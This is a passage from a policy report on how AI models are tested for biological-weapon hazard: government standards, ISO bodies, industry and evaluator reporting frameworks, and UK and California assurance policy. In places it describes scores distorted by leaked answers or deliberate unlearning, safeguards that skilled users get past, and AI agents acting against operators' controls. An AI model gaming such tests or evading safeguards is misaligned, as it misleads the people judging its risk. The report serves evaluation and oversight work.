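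Scale also found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious the potential misuse was matched the experts' only weakly. Sehwag does not report how closely the experts agreed with one another. If the experts often disagreed, part of the mismatch would reflect the difficulty of rating severity rather than a failing of the models.

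Scale has not made the data public. Its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test itself, so governments need tests the models have never seen. He also said that Scale could repeat the exercise for any subject the government cares about, but that the government must do the analysis and make the policy decisions. That division of labour is reasonable, but a biological test built this way would, like DualChem, not establish what score should cause concern.

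### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026, NIST's centre appears to have published no standard for evaluating biological hazard. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre will concentrate on. It also assigns the centre to help industry write voluntary standards. A presentation that March listed building and maintaining evaluations related to national security among the centre's tasks (NIST, 2026). The centre's mandate would therefore cover a biological standard, but the centre has so far used it for other work.

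The centre's recent guidance has focused on AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act against their operators' controls during training or testing. The centre developed the practices with two security agencies, drawing on established procedures for handling cyber incidents. Biology has no equally well-tried procedures for the centre to adapt.

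A classified biological standard could exist without appearing in the public record. It would help the government judge models, but a private evaluator without clearance could not use it.

### Two cases where the government set a yardstick

The American government has acted more decisively in two related fields, screening DNA orders and testing models for cyberattack capabilities. In both, officials had an advantage that evaluators of biological AI lack.

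Companies that make synthetic DNA check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. Many have done so voluntarily since 2009, and the federal government issued guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers should buy only from providers that screen. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the agency's programme on the potential misuse of DNA synthesis. NIST has also worked with screening software developers on shared sets of test sequences.

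Screening is easier to standardise than hazard testing of language models because the government already keeps lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. An evaluator can label a set of test sequences in advance and count a tool's mistakes. If a tool flags 196 of 200 listed sequences and 8 of 800 harmless ones, it catches 98% of the first group and raises a false alarm on 1% of the second. Another laboratory could check the count. Language models have no such labels, so evaluators cannot count a hazard test's mistakes this way.

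The advantage shrinks when an AI tool has altered or designed the sequence being screened. Such a sequence may look unlike anything on a list, and the screener then has to predict what it does, which is the same problem that evaluators of biological models face. The policy has also been less stable than the technique. President Trump ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025, and Hopkins and colleagues still cited the delay as an obstacle that October.

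For cyberattacks, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for a test of the models themselves, a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build the test and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer of such a model for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to a first group of trusted partners.

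Several things made this possible. Testers can let a model attack a test network, so the score is closely related to the harm. The NSA has its own experts in attacking and defending networks. The agencies did not need anyone else's agreement, since only the government would apply the test. A mistake about the threshold has fairly minor consequences for a developer, because it affects who sees the model early. A certificate that a developer could show to a court would need a much better supported threshold.

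The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and position to catch errors. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as one run by the non-profit MITRE, check the government's evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Like accreditation, the proposal separates the tester from the authority that relies on the test, but it needs only a handful of testers whom the government already knows.

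The government could copy the arrangement for biology. A classified biological benchmark would settle who decides and keep the questions from attackers and developers. It would not show that a model's score reflected danger, because the agencies would have no biological equivalent of the test network. Secrecy would make that weakness harder for outside scientists to notice.

### ISO, IEC and the European bodies

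The formal standards bodies work more slowly than NIST and on broader subjects. The standards most likely to come up in discussions of biological AI cover organisations, general testing techniques, particular uses of AI, or DNA manufacture.

| Standard | What it governs | Who applies it | What it leaves open for biological hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Companies that build or use AI | Which biological tests to run, and what result is acceptable |
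| ISO/IEC 42006 | How certifiers audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification bodies | Whether a company's biological tests work |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | General techniques for testing AI, drawing on software testing | Testers of AI systems | The tasks, correct answers and limits |
| CEN-CENELEC standards for the EU AI Act | Matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity in "high-risk" AI systems | Providers of those systems | Misuse of general-purpose models, which the Act handles under other rules |
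| ISO 20688-2 | Production and quality control of synthetic genes, including biosecurity | Companies that make DNA | AI models |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard a developer is most likely to mention. A company that follows it has to assess the risks and effects of its AI, which for a biological model should include misuse. But the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the auditor checks whether it applies them consistently. Two developers could both hold valid certificates even though one ran extensive biological tests and the other recorded its reasons for deciding that a literature review was enough.

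Accreditation for this standard is well under way and shows how the process works once a standard has been written. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies, including BSI, were close to accreditation and that another 12 were progressing their applications. Its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS had also set up an advisory committee "to define what good looks like", so even a finished standard needed further expert interpretation before assessors could apply it. The process took nearly two years, even though certifiers have audited management systems in other fields for decades.

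The other two AI entries help less than their titles suggest. The ISO/IEC 42119 series could improve an evaluator's test plans and records in any subject, and its planned part on red-teaming might help standardise how evaluators report that work, but evaluators would still need a virologist to judge what to look for. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules on uses such as recruitment and medical devices. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Hopkins and colleagues hoped a certificate would have this sort of legal value. Large general-purpose models fall under separate duties, for which the European Commission has relied on a code of practice.

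ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is the only one of the five with biosecurity requirements. It applies to the company that makes a gene, not to the model that may have designed it. An accredited certifier could check that the company screens its orders, which would help guard against misuse of biological models whatever evaluators find out about the models.

### A public standard and a secret test

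The missing method would be hard to issue as a conventional standard. Standards bodies make their documents available to anyone who wants to apply them, and European Accreditation expects a standard method to be public. But a biological hazard test loses much of its value once its questions are public, and some questions may be dangerous to publish.

Leaked answers and unlearning can both greatly distort a score. A model that would otherwise answer 44% of the questions correctly will score just over 50% if it has memorised the answers to a random 11% of the set. Unlearning is the more serious worry for a hazard test, because a developer gains from a low score. If a model would answer 62% correctly but its developer trains it to fail a random fifth of the questions, it will score just under 50%. It would pass under a limit of 50%, but its ability to help with the other tasks in the field would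 be almost unchanged. A developer could do this without bad intentions, by using a public benchmark to remove hazardous knowledge and then reporting the score on the same benchmark.

Publishing the test could also help an attacker directly. A realistic test identifies the steps that experts consider difficult, and its marking guide contains the solutions, so publishing a more realistic test could do more harm.

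Even a test that stayed secret would become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information, while a smaller set of difficult tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in those difficult tasks, which specialists think are relevant to real risks.

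The simplest version of the theory shows how a question wears out. If θ is a model's ability and b the question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer and the information that the question provides are:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

information = P(1 − P)

When a question's difficulty equals the model's ability, P is 50% and the information is 0.25. When the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 units, P rises to about 95% and the information falls to 0.045, so an evaluator would need five to six times as many of these questions to measure the model equally well. ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard and reviews it at least every five years. A standard that fixed the questions themselves might well be uninformative by the time it was published.

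The usual answer is to publish the procedure and keep the questions private. Scale has done roughly this with DualChem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the private evaluator Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with biological weapons. Gray Swan publishes results for 54 models and an account of its method but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Others therefore cannot repeat the measurement to check its figures. A standards body that took this route would have to define the questions by properties such as subject, difficulty and the checks experts made on them, then show that two sets with the same properties give similar scores. Exam boards do this routinely, but they can calibrate their questions on thousands of candidates, whereas an evaluator has a few dozen models, many of them closely related.

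Testing can also expose the questions, because most evaluators reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, where the developer may be able to see every prompt. Suppose an organiser keeps a bank of 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each test. After k tests, a developer that kept the prompts would have seen about 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the bank, which is 41% after five tests and 65% after ten. The organiser would have to keep writing questions or find a way to test the model without showing them to the developer. Under NIST's new testing programme, developers submit their models to a closed environment, which works best for those willing to hand a model over. NIST's AI centre is also working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

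Keeping the test questions private makes disputes harder to settle. A developer whose model fails may reasonably ask to see what it got wrong, and scientists who doubt the test may want to check the answers. An accreditation assessor with the right expertise and clearance could examine the questions on their behalf, but few people know both virology and AI evaluation, and some of them will have written the questions.

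Accreditation makes secrecy even harder, because its purpose is to increase the number of organisations that can run the test. If 20 evaluators hold the same questions, one careless evaluator can spoil them for everyone. A single host could keep the questions and do the scoring, as NIST does on its own platform. The evaluators' main task would then be elicitation, on questions they might never see in full, and an accreditation body would have to judge how well they do it.

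## What the Frontier Model Forum, NTI and evaluators have agreed

Private organisations have written more about biological testing than NIST or ISO has. Since December 2024, an industry body, several evaluators, a think tank and an international working group have published definitions, checklists, codes of conduct and thresholds, all of them voluntary. An accreditation body that wanted to use one of these documents would first have to work out whether it specifies the vocabulary for describing a test, the contents of a report, the evaluator's conduct or the test itself.

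### Shared words

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote a taxonomy of biological evaluations with experts from its member companies and outside specialists. The taxonomy appeared on 20 December 2024, according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*.

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy classifies tests by method and domain. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies, often of uplift. The domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes, where the model does the work itself instead of advising someone. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six steps of an attack, from the first idea to amplifying the effects. Tests that evaluators run after the developer has added protections also count as safeguard evaluations.

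The labels make it easier to see what the field does. An appendix lists 18 public papers and reports, of which 12 used benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies (some combined two methods). But two tests with the same labels can have little else in common. A quiz on virology facts and a set of troubleshooting problems might both be benchmarks of hazardous biological knowledge, yet a model could do well on one and badly on the other. An assessor could check that an evaluator had labelled its test correctly, but that is a very small part of checking the test.

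The Frontier Model Forum wrote the taxonomy for language models, so the taxonomy covers a chatbot that helps someone use a biological design tool but not the tool itself. In a July 2026 brief on agents, the Forum warned that leading models may become able to imitate some functions of restricted biological tools. An evaluator who tested only the restricted tool and its access controls would miss this.

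The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses similar terms for safeguards. It separates methods that limit a model's knowledge, such as filtering its training data, from methods that change its behavior. The Forum does not say which combination works best, because researchers are still studying how to measure safeguards' resistance to attack.

### What a report should contain

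The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information about an evaluation by who should see it. The public should get the research question, the general method, the background of any human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations. Reports on benchmarks should include one example question, with hazardous details removed. Governments, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors may also see the full threat model (a description of who might attack and how) and the detailed methods and interpretation. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets should go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a security agency. The Forum suggests evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

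An assessor would have trouble checking compliance, because the right tier can depend on the result. This is true of four of the 11 items on the public list, including the names of the models tested and the main findings. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts it consulted want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a capability. Both positions are sensible, but together they mean that a reassuring result comes with more detail than a worrying one. Readers who know this may infer bad news from a report with little detail.

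*STREAM (ChemBio)* is easier to check. Tegan McCaslin and seven colleagues, from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University, wrote it after consulting 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the capability and type of attacker the test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence for or against the capability, and an example question.
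- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answers, who graded the responses and how closely the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
- **Performance:** typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
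- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test, who they were and how much time they had, or a reason for making no human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion about risk, the results that would have changed it, the likely improvement over the coming months, the time staff had to consider the findings before release, and any serious disagreements.

Each criterion sets out a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point if it also supplies all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. Evaluators may leave out sensitive details without losing points if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This is a good way to handle secrecy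 in reporting, though few bodies have the expertise to vouch.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three settled disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. Each model's best-reported evaluation at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Seven of the criteria were not even partly met in any report. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have overturned its conclusions.

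Reed and colleagues say that applying the criteria required some judgement and that reasonable people could score some items differently. All three had also helped write STREAM. An accreditation body would want to know how often people new to the standard agree on a score before they discuss it. This seems manageable, because checking whether a report states the number of questions is much easier than rating a model's danger.

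The exercise also showed how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer per question, but SecureBio, which made the test, recommends asking for every correct statement. With five statements, a guesser would pick a single correct one 20% of the time but find the exact set only about 3% of the time. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. On a test of 322 questions, a gap of 9 points is a little over two standard errors, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

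STREAM applies only to benchmarks, though it includes some preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies. It also scores only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks.

### How an evaluator should behave

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has written a standard for evaluators' conduct called AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop it and describes how it meets the standard under five headings:

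- **Access:** SecureBio asks for the model as the developer plans to release it and for a version without safety training or filters. It says publicly if its access was inadequate.
- **Conflicts of interest:** SecureBio sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment, but payment never depends on the result, and it discloses the funding.
- **Independence of analysis:** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its public report.
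- **Transparency:** SecureBio discloses its tests, settings, results and period of access.
- **Sensitive information:** SecureBio withholds dangerous material and genuine trade secrets. Developers see the report in advance but cannot remove unfavourable findings.

An assessor could check most of these commitments from contracts, correspondence with the developer and drafts of a report. Some are also visible to outsiders. For example, SecureBio disclosed in its assessment of GPT-5.5 that it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that the biological content filter was off throughout. The commitments also fit well with the impartiality and record-keeping that ISO/IEC 17025 requires, so they could help an evaluator meet a competence standard.

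AEF-1 protects an evaluator's freedom to choose its methods, which a method standard would restrict. The two are compatible if AEF-1 protects that freedom from developers but not from standards bodies. Two evaluators could follow AEF-1 and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they ran different biology tests.

To protect its tests, SecureBio also withholds the solutions to its private tasks from companies, reports only summary scores so that developers cannot train for particular questions, and plants marker text that helps reveal leaks. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the other tasks.

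A holdout set detects only fairly large leaks unless it is big. Suppose a model gets 62% of 300 shared tasks right but only 50% of 100 holdout tasks. If the two sets are equally difficult, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 300 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

The 12-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to arouse suspicion. An evaluator would probably miss a leak that raised the score by 5 points. An assessor could usefully require this calculation from any evaluator that keeps its questions private.

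The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments, which takes the developer's perspective, says outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test its conclusions with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation can mean repeating a test, reviewing its design, or checking whether the safety argument follows from the evidence. For example, an assessor reviewing the design of a biological knowledge test would ask whether it measures dangerous ability or only general microbiology. This is the right question, but the Forum gives no criterion for answering it, and two competent reviewers could disagree.

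The Forum describes what its members do or are considering, and says there are no prescribed standards yet. It lists accrediting assessors among the areas that need more work, and plans a later publication relating its categories to established terms for testing and accreditation. An accreditation body could use the report to write a scope, since repeating the developer's test and designing a new one are clearly different services. The body could not use it to judge whether an assessor had done either well.

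*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels could prevent a short review from passing as a thorough one. An assessor could check how long the auditor worked and what it saw, but the level would not specify which biology test to run.

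### When a result should cause alarm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* comes closest to an industry agreement on how to interpret results. It compares the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025. With slight variations, a model crosses these thresholds when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. The Forum found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled attackers. Several companies also had thresholds for help to experts.

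The companies disagreed about which baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic the online resources of 2023, and Amazon other tools available to the public now. Suppose that 2% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's tools and 9% with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 4.5 times OpenAI's baseline but 1.5 times Amazon's. The Forum sees merit in both fixed and current baselines. A fixed baseline stops the standard from drifting as each new model joins the tools that the next one is compared with, but it becomes less realistic over time.

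The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is still undefined. The agreement on wording may not last. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold referred to helping a "low-resourced actor" cause mass casualties, but by 2026 it referred to expected harm.

The Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, since no single evaluation is likely to be conclusive. It lists tasks that would be strong indicators if a model did them much better than existing resources, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or planning and carrying out biological research independently. But it says the exact combination of evidence needed remains unclear. An assessor could verify that a developer had a threshold and had considered several tests, but not that it had reached the right conclusion.

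*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes an invented example of a concrete decision rule. In it, a company raises a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks or raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. An assessor could easily apply this rule if the tests were specified. The five conditions only illustrate good reporting, and nobody has proposed them as a standard.

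In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI adds only about 11 points to novices' success even at the upper end of the confidence interval, so the trial would clearly not meet the 30-point condition. A rule that measured uplift as a ratio might well treat the same trial as inconclusive, so evaluators could agree on every detail of how to run such a trial and still disagree about what it showed.

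Safeguards have the same problem. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that there is no agreed way to judge whether they work. Its seven recommendations would have developers:

- report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards block harmless requests;
- report in a standard form how easily users can get past the safeguards and how the model performs when they do;
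- judge the safeguards separately for each way of offering the model, since a public chatbot and a service for businesses may have different protections;
- specify how the safeguards become stricter as the model's capabilities grow;
- report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
- give vetted scientists broader access as models become more useful to research;
- add other oversight where they relax the restrictions for those scientists.

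An assessor could check whether a developer had reported these things. GovAI also outlines composite "safeguard levels", which would combine several results to judge whether a model's protections are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. These levels would be very useful to a certifier, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give a high refusal rate if a skilled user can get past the safeguards in an afternoon. GovAI describes its framework as preliminary.

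### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a group for people whose organisations develop or conduct biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SecureBio provides technical advice. NTI says the group will publish its findings on methods, voluntary reporting conventions and research priorities.

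NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out four lines of work.

**Comparability.** The group defines a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the model and its prompts, tools, settings and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation effort. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, a setting that evaluators do not always report. Using published evaluations, the group will identify what must stay the same for a fair comparison and what evaluators need only report. If the evidence does not support a comparison, the group will say so and describe the study that would.

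To conclude that a model increases risk, an evaluator needs a threat model that specifies the attacker, the setting and the route to harm, and evidence that the model removes an obstacle on that route or makes the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the attacker still lacks materials or practical skill. Evidence that a system can troubleshoot a failed experiment may mean more. The group will match existing tests to published threat models and look for terms that evaluators use differently.

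**Validation.** The group will examine whether tasks measure what evaluators intend, whether scores are stable across repeated runs, graders and versions of a test, and whether benchmarks have leaked or become too easy. It will also study how test scores relate to the results of uplift studies. It may outline new studies, but other organisations would have to carry them out.

The group will work out what further evidence each kind of finding needs before anyone relies on it in a decision. For example, a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluator tried hard enough to elicit it.

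The planned products include a research agenda, a taxonomy and a reporting template. The taxonomy would go further than the Frontier Model Forum's by separating what an evaluator tests from what the findings can establish, so a test of whether a model refuses requests could not count as evidence that it lacks the knowledge to answer them. The template would have fields for the objective, the system, the procedure, the results, the assumptions and uncertainties, and the decision the finding should inform. An assessor could check a completed template much as they would a STREAM report.

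NTI also plans an exercise in which participants apply one finding, perhaps from a trial like Hong and colleagues', to decisions about safeguards and release. If participants disagreed about whether to require stricter safeguards, the exercise would show whether they interpreted the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or had different thresholds for acting. This could be the most useful of the planned products, because none of the existing documents separates these causes of disagreement. Identifying the causes would not resolve the disagreement, and NTI does not promise a common threshold.

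The group's participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and may not share exact prompts, unpublished test questions or confidential results. NTI invites the participants and does not publish their names, and nobody may attribute remarks to them. The restriction to public information probably allows Chinese and American evaluators to take part, and it reduces the risk that a meeting about misuse spreads harmful information. But it also prevents the group from reading the private questions whose validity matters most, and from comparing unpublished results that might show that two methods disagree. The group can still find that a published account is inadequate and recommend that someone with access investigate.

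The group will not conduct or certify evaluations of individual models, audit or endorse companies' safety frameworks, or make release decisions. An evaluator could not present its participation as a sign of approval. NTI says of capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." A certifier who treated a passing score as proof of low risk would be making a claim that this group of evaluators has declined to make.

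### Whether shared reporting has to come first

Most of these organisations have started with reporting, which is a reasonable place to start because evaluators cannot tell whether two methods conflict until they know what each one involved. The two versions of the virology test gave different impressions of o3's progress, and a reader who didn't know the format had changed could have attributed the difference to the model, the test or chance. NTI says that differences in methods can make findings about one model look inconsistent, which weakens the evidence governments rely on.

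Better reporting would also help evaluators improve their tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that companies often disclose so little about their methods and results that outsiders know very little about the quality of most evaluations other than public benchmarks. Epoch AI, which published it, doubted that concern about dangerous information fully explained this. McCaslin and colleagues point out that clinical medicine and machine learning adopted reporting checklists when they faced similar problems. Reporting also takes far less work than a laboratory trial, since evaluators can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences.

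NTI says that reporting can show whether evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but not whether two methods measure the same thing. To find that out, someone still has to run a virology quiz and a laboratory trial on the same models and compare the results, and they can do this before the reporting template is perfect. The argument therefore supports putting reporting first when evaluators want to compare existing methods, but it is a weak reason to delay validating them.

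### Who writes the guidance

Developers write much of the guidance on how to test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers reflect its member firms' preliminary thinking, and its report on third-party assessments describes their practices. Members know more than outsiders about how their models behave, and the Forum consulted external specialists on much of this work, but some of the Forum's choices suit developers.

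Elicitation is the clearest example. The Forum notes that many experts want evaluators to publish how they enhanced a model's performance, but it found too little consensus and recommended sharing the details only within trusted networks. The details might help an attacker, and STREAM also allows evaluators to withhold sensitive techniques. But STREAM gives such a report full credit only if an independent body vouches for what is missing. Under the Forum's tiers, the public may not learn what was left out. The online post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accuses developers of underestimating their models through poor elicitation and of sharing too little for outsiders to tell how serious the problem is. The Forum's recommendation would leave most outsiders unable to check that accusation.

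Access is another example. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and says that a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". SecureBio routinely asks for such a version. The Forum also describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve assessors. An accreditation scheme that adopted this guidance unchanged would therefore certify assessors for work whose limits the developer sets.

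Developers don't always follow the Forum's advice either. In March 2025 it recommended publishing an example question from each benchmark, except when the material is dangerous. Reed and colleagues studied three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published over the following months, and none included an example question.

STREAM, AEF-1 and GovAI's report come from outside the large companies, and their recommendations are generally more demanding. They are not fully independent, because McCaslin and colleagues consulted people at the companies and SecureBio sometimes accepts developers' money to cover its costs. The group involved is also small. SecureBio employs two of STREAM's eight authors, helped develop AEF-1, advises the NTI working group and makes some of the tests. This is probably unavoidable in such a new field, but an accreditation body would need assessors who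 had not written the rules, built the tests or worked for the companies.

The table below lists what each group of documents settles and what an assessor could check.

| What evaluators need to agree on | Documents | Could an assessor check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Words for describing a test | Frontier Model Forum taxonomies; NTI taxonomy (planned) | Yes, but only that the labels are right |
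| Contents of a report | *STREAM (ChemBio)*; Frontier Model Forum reporting tiers; NTI template (planned) | Largely for STREAM; with difficulty for the tiers, which depend on the result |
| The evaluator's conduct | AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices | Mostly, from contracts, correspondence and drafts |
| Type and depth of outside review | Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments; AI Assurance Levels | Yes for time, access and type of service; no for whether the test was valid |
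| When a capability should cause alarm | Frontier Model Forum thresholds | Only that a threshold exists, since "significant" has no agreed value |
| Strength of safeguards | GovAI recommendations | Reporting, yes; adequacy, not yet |
| An agreed test with an agreed reading | None | Nothing to check |

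## Governments that waited and governments that went ahead

Governments that want outside evaluators to check AI models must decide whether to recognise those evaluators before there is an agreed biological test. The British government concluded in 2025 that accrediting firms would achieve little for now, and started instead with the people who work in them. A year later California passed a law under which organisations can seek official designation as verifiers and propose their own tests. Illinois, the European Union and the signatories of a White House accord have settled on outside checks but have no public body to decide who is competent to carry them out.

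### Britain starts with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of firms that check other companies' AI systems: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes a firm uses, or accrediting the firm itself. The government counted over 524 companies in the market, which was worth about £1 billion a year, but said the quality of their services was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

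Officials saw accrediting firms as difficult because services vary so much that it would be hard to write requirements to suit every provider, and because the standards that accredited firms could apply were few and narrow. Officials expected accreditation to do little for quality in the near term, except perhaps where an accredited body certifies a firm's management system, as UKAS was already arranging for ISO/IEC 42001.

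Process certification is the closest of the three to what biology lacks, because it would put a quality mark on a particular method. The government objected that certification is costly and slow. Certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms decide against it. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certificate makes it harder to change a method when practice improves. The government's last objection was that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". This objection is stronger in biology than in bias testing, where the ISO/IEC 24027 standard already describes ways to measure bias. A certified virology test would look to customers like one that virologists had agreed on.

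Professional certification avoids the problem because it requires agreement on skills, which is easier to reach than agreement on a hazard test. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a competence standard for people in cybersecurity and its specialisms, but the government thought it might be premature to create a regulated professional body immediately. It first wanted a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, and it suggested AI auditing as the first specialism to certify.

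The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, launched in June 2026 and led by BCS, the professional body for computing, has that job. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in its first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance work requires;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners;
- requirements for the information that assurance providers need from the firms they assess;
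- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' frameworks;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether to certify or register its members.

The consortium's founding members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, but no biosecurity organisation. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium has an initial term of one year. *One year on*, an update by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, described the code, the skills framework and the information requirements as still in progress.

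Neither the roadmap nor the consortium's plan mentions biology. The roadmap suggests building the skills framework on cybersecurity, data science, software development, internal auditing and privacy, so a registered practitioner might know nothing about viruses. A virologist would also not learn which test to use by registering. Registration could still help with accreditation later, since ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent.

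The information requirements could help evaluators of biological AI sooner. If the consortium listed a version of the model without safeguards as something a capability test needs, an evaluator such as SecureBio could point to the list in negotiations. The roadmap also mentions a pilot by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined of secure computing environments for evaluation, which might let evaluators test a model without revealing their questions. The National Physical Laboratory has since launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which would be a natural place to study whether biological tests are valid, if it takes up the subject.

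While the profession develops, Britain relies mainly on the institute's own tests of new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, they write, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. They propose that the institute help set requirements for assurance firms and that UKAS check the firms against them. More firms would reduce Britain's dependence on one tester, but they too would need developers' permission to test models.

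### California lets the applicant propose the test

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued for acting now because the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework". The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

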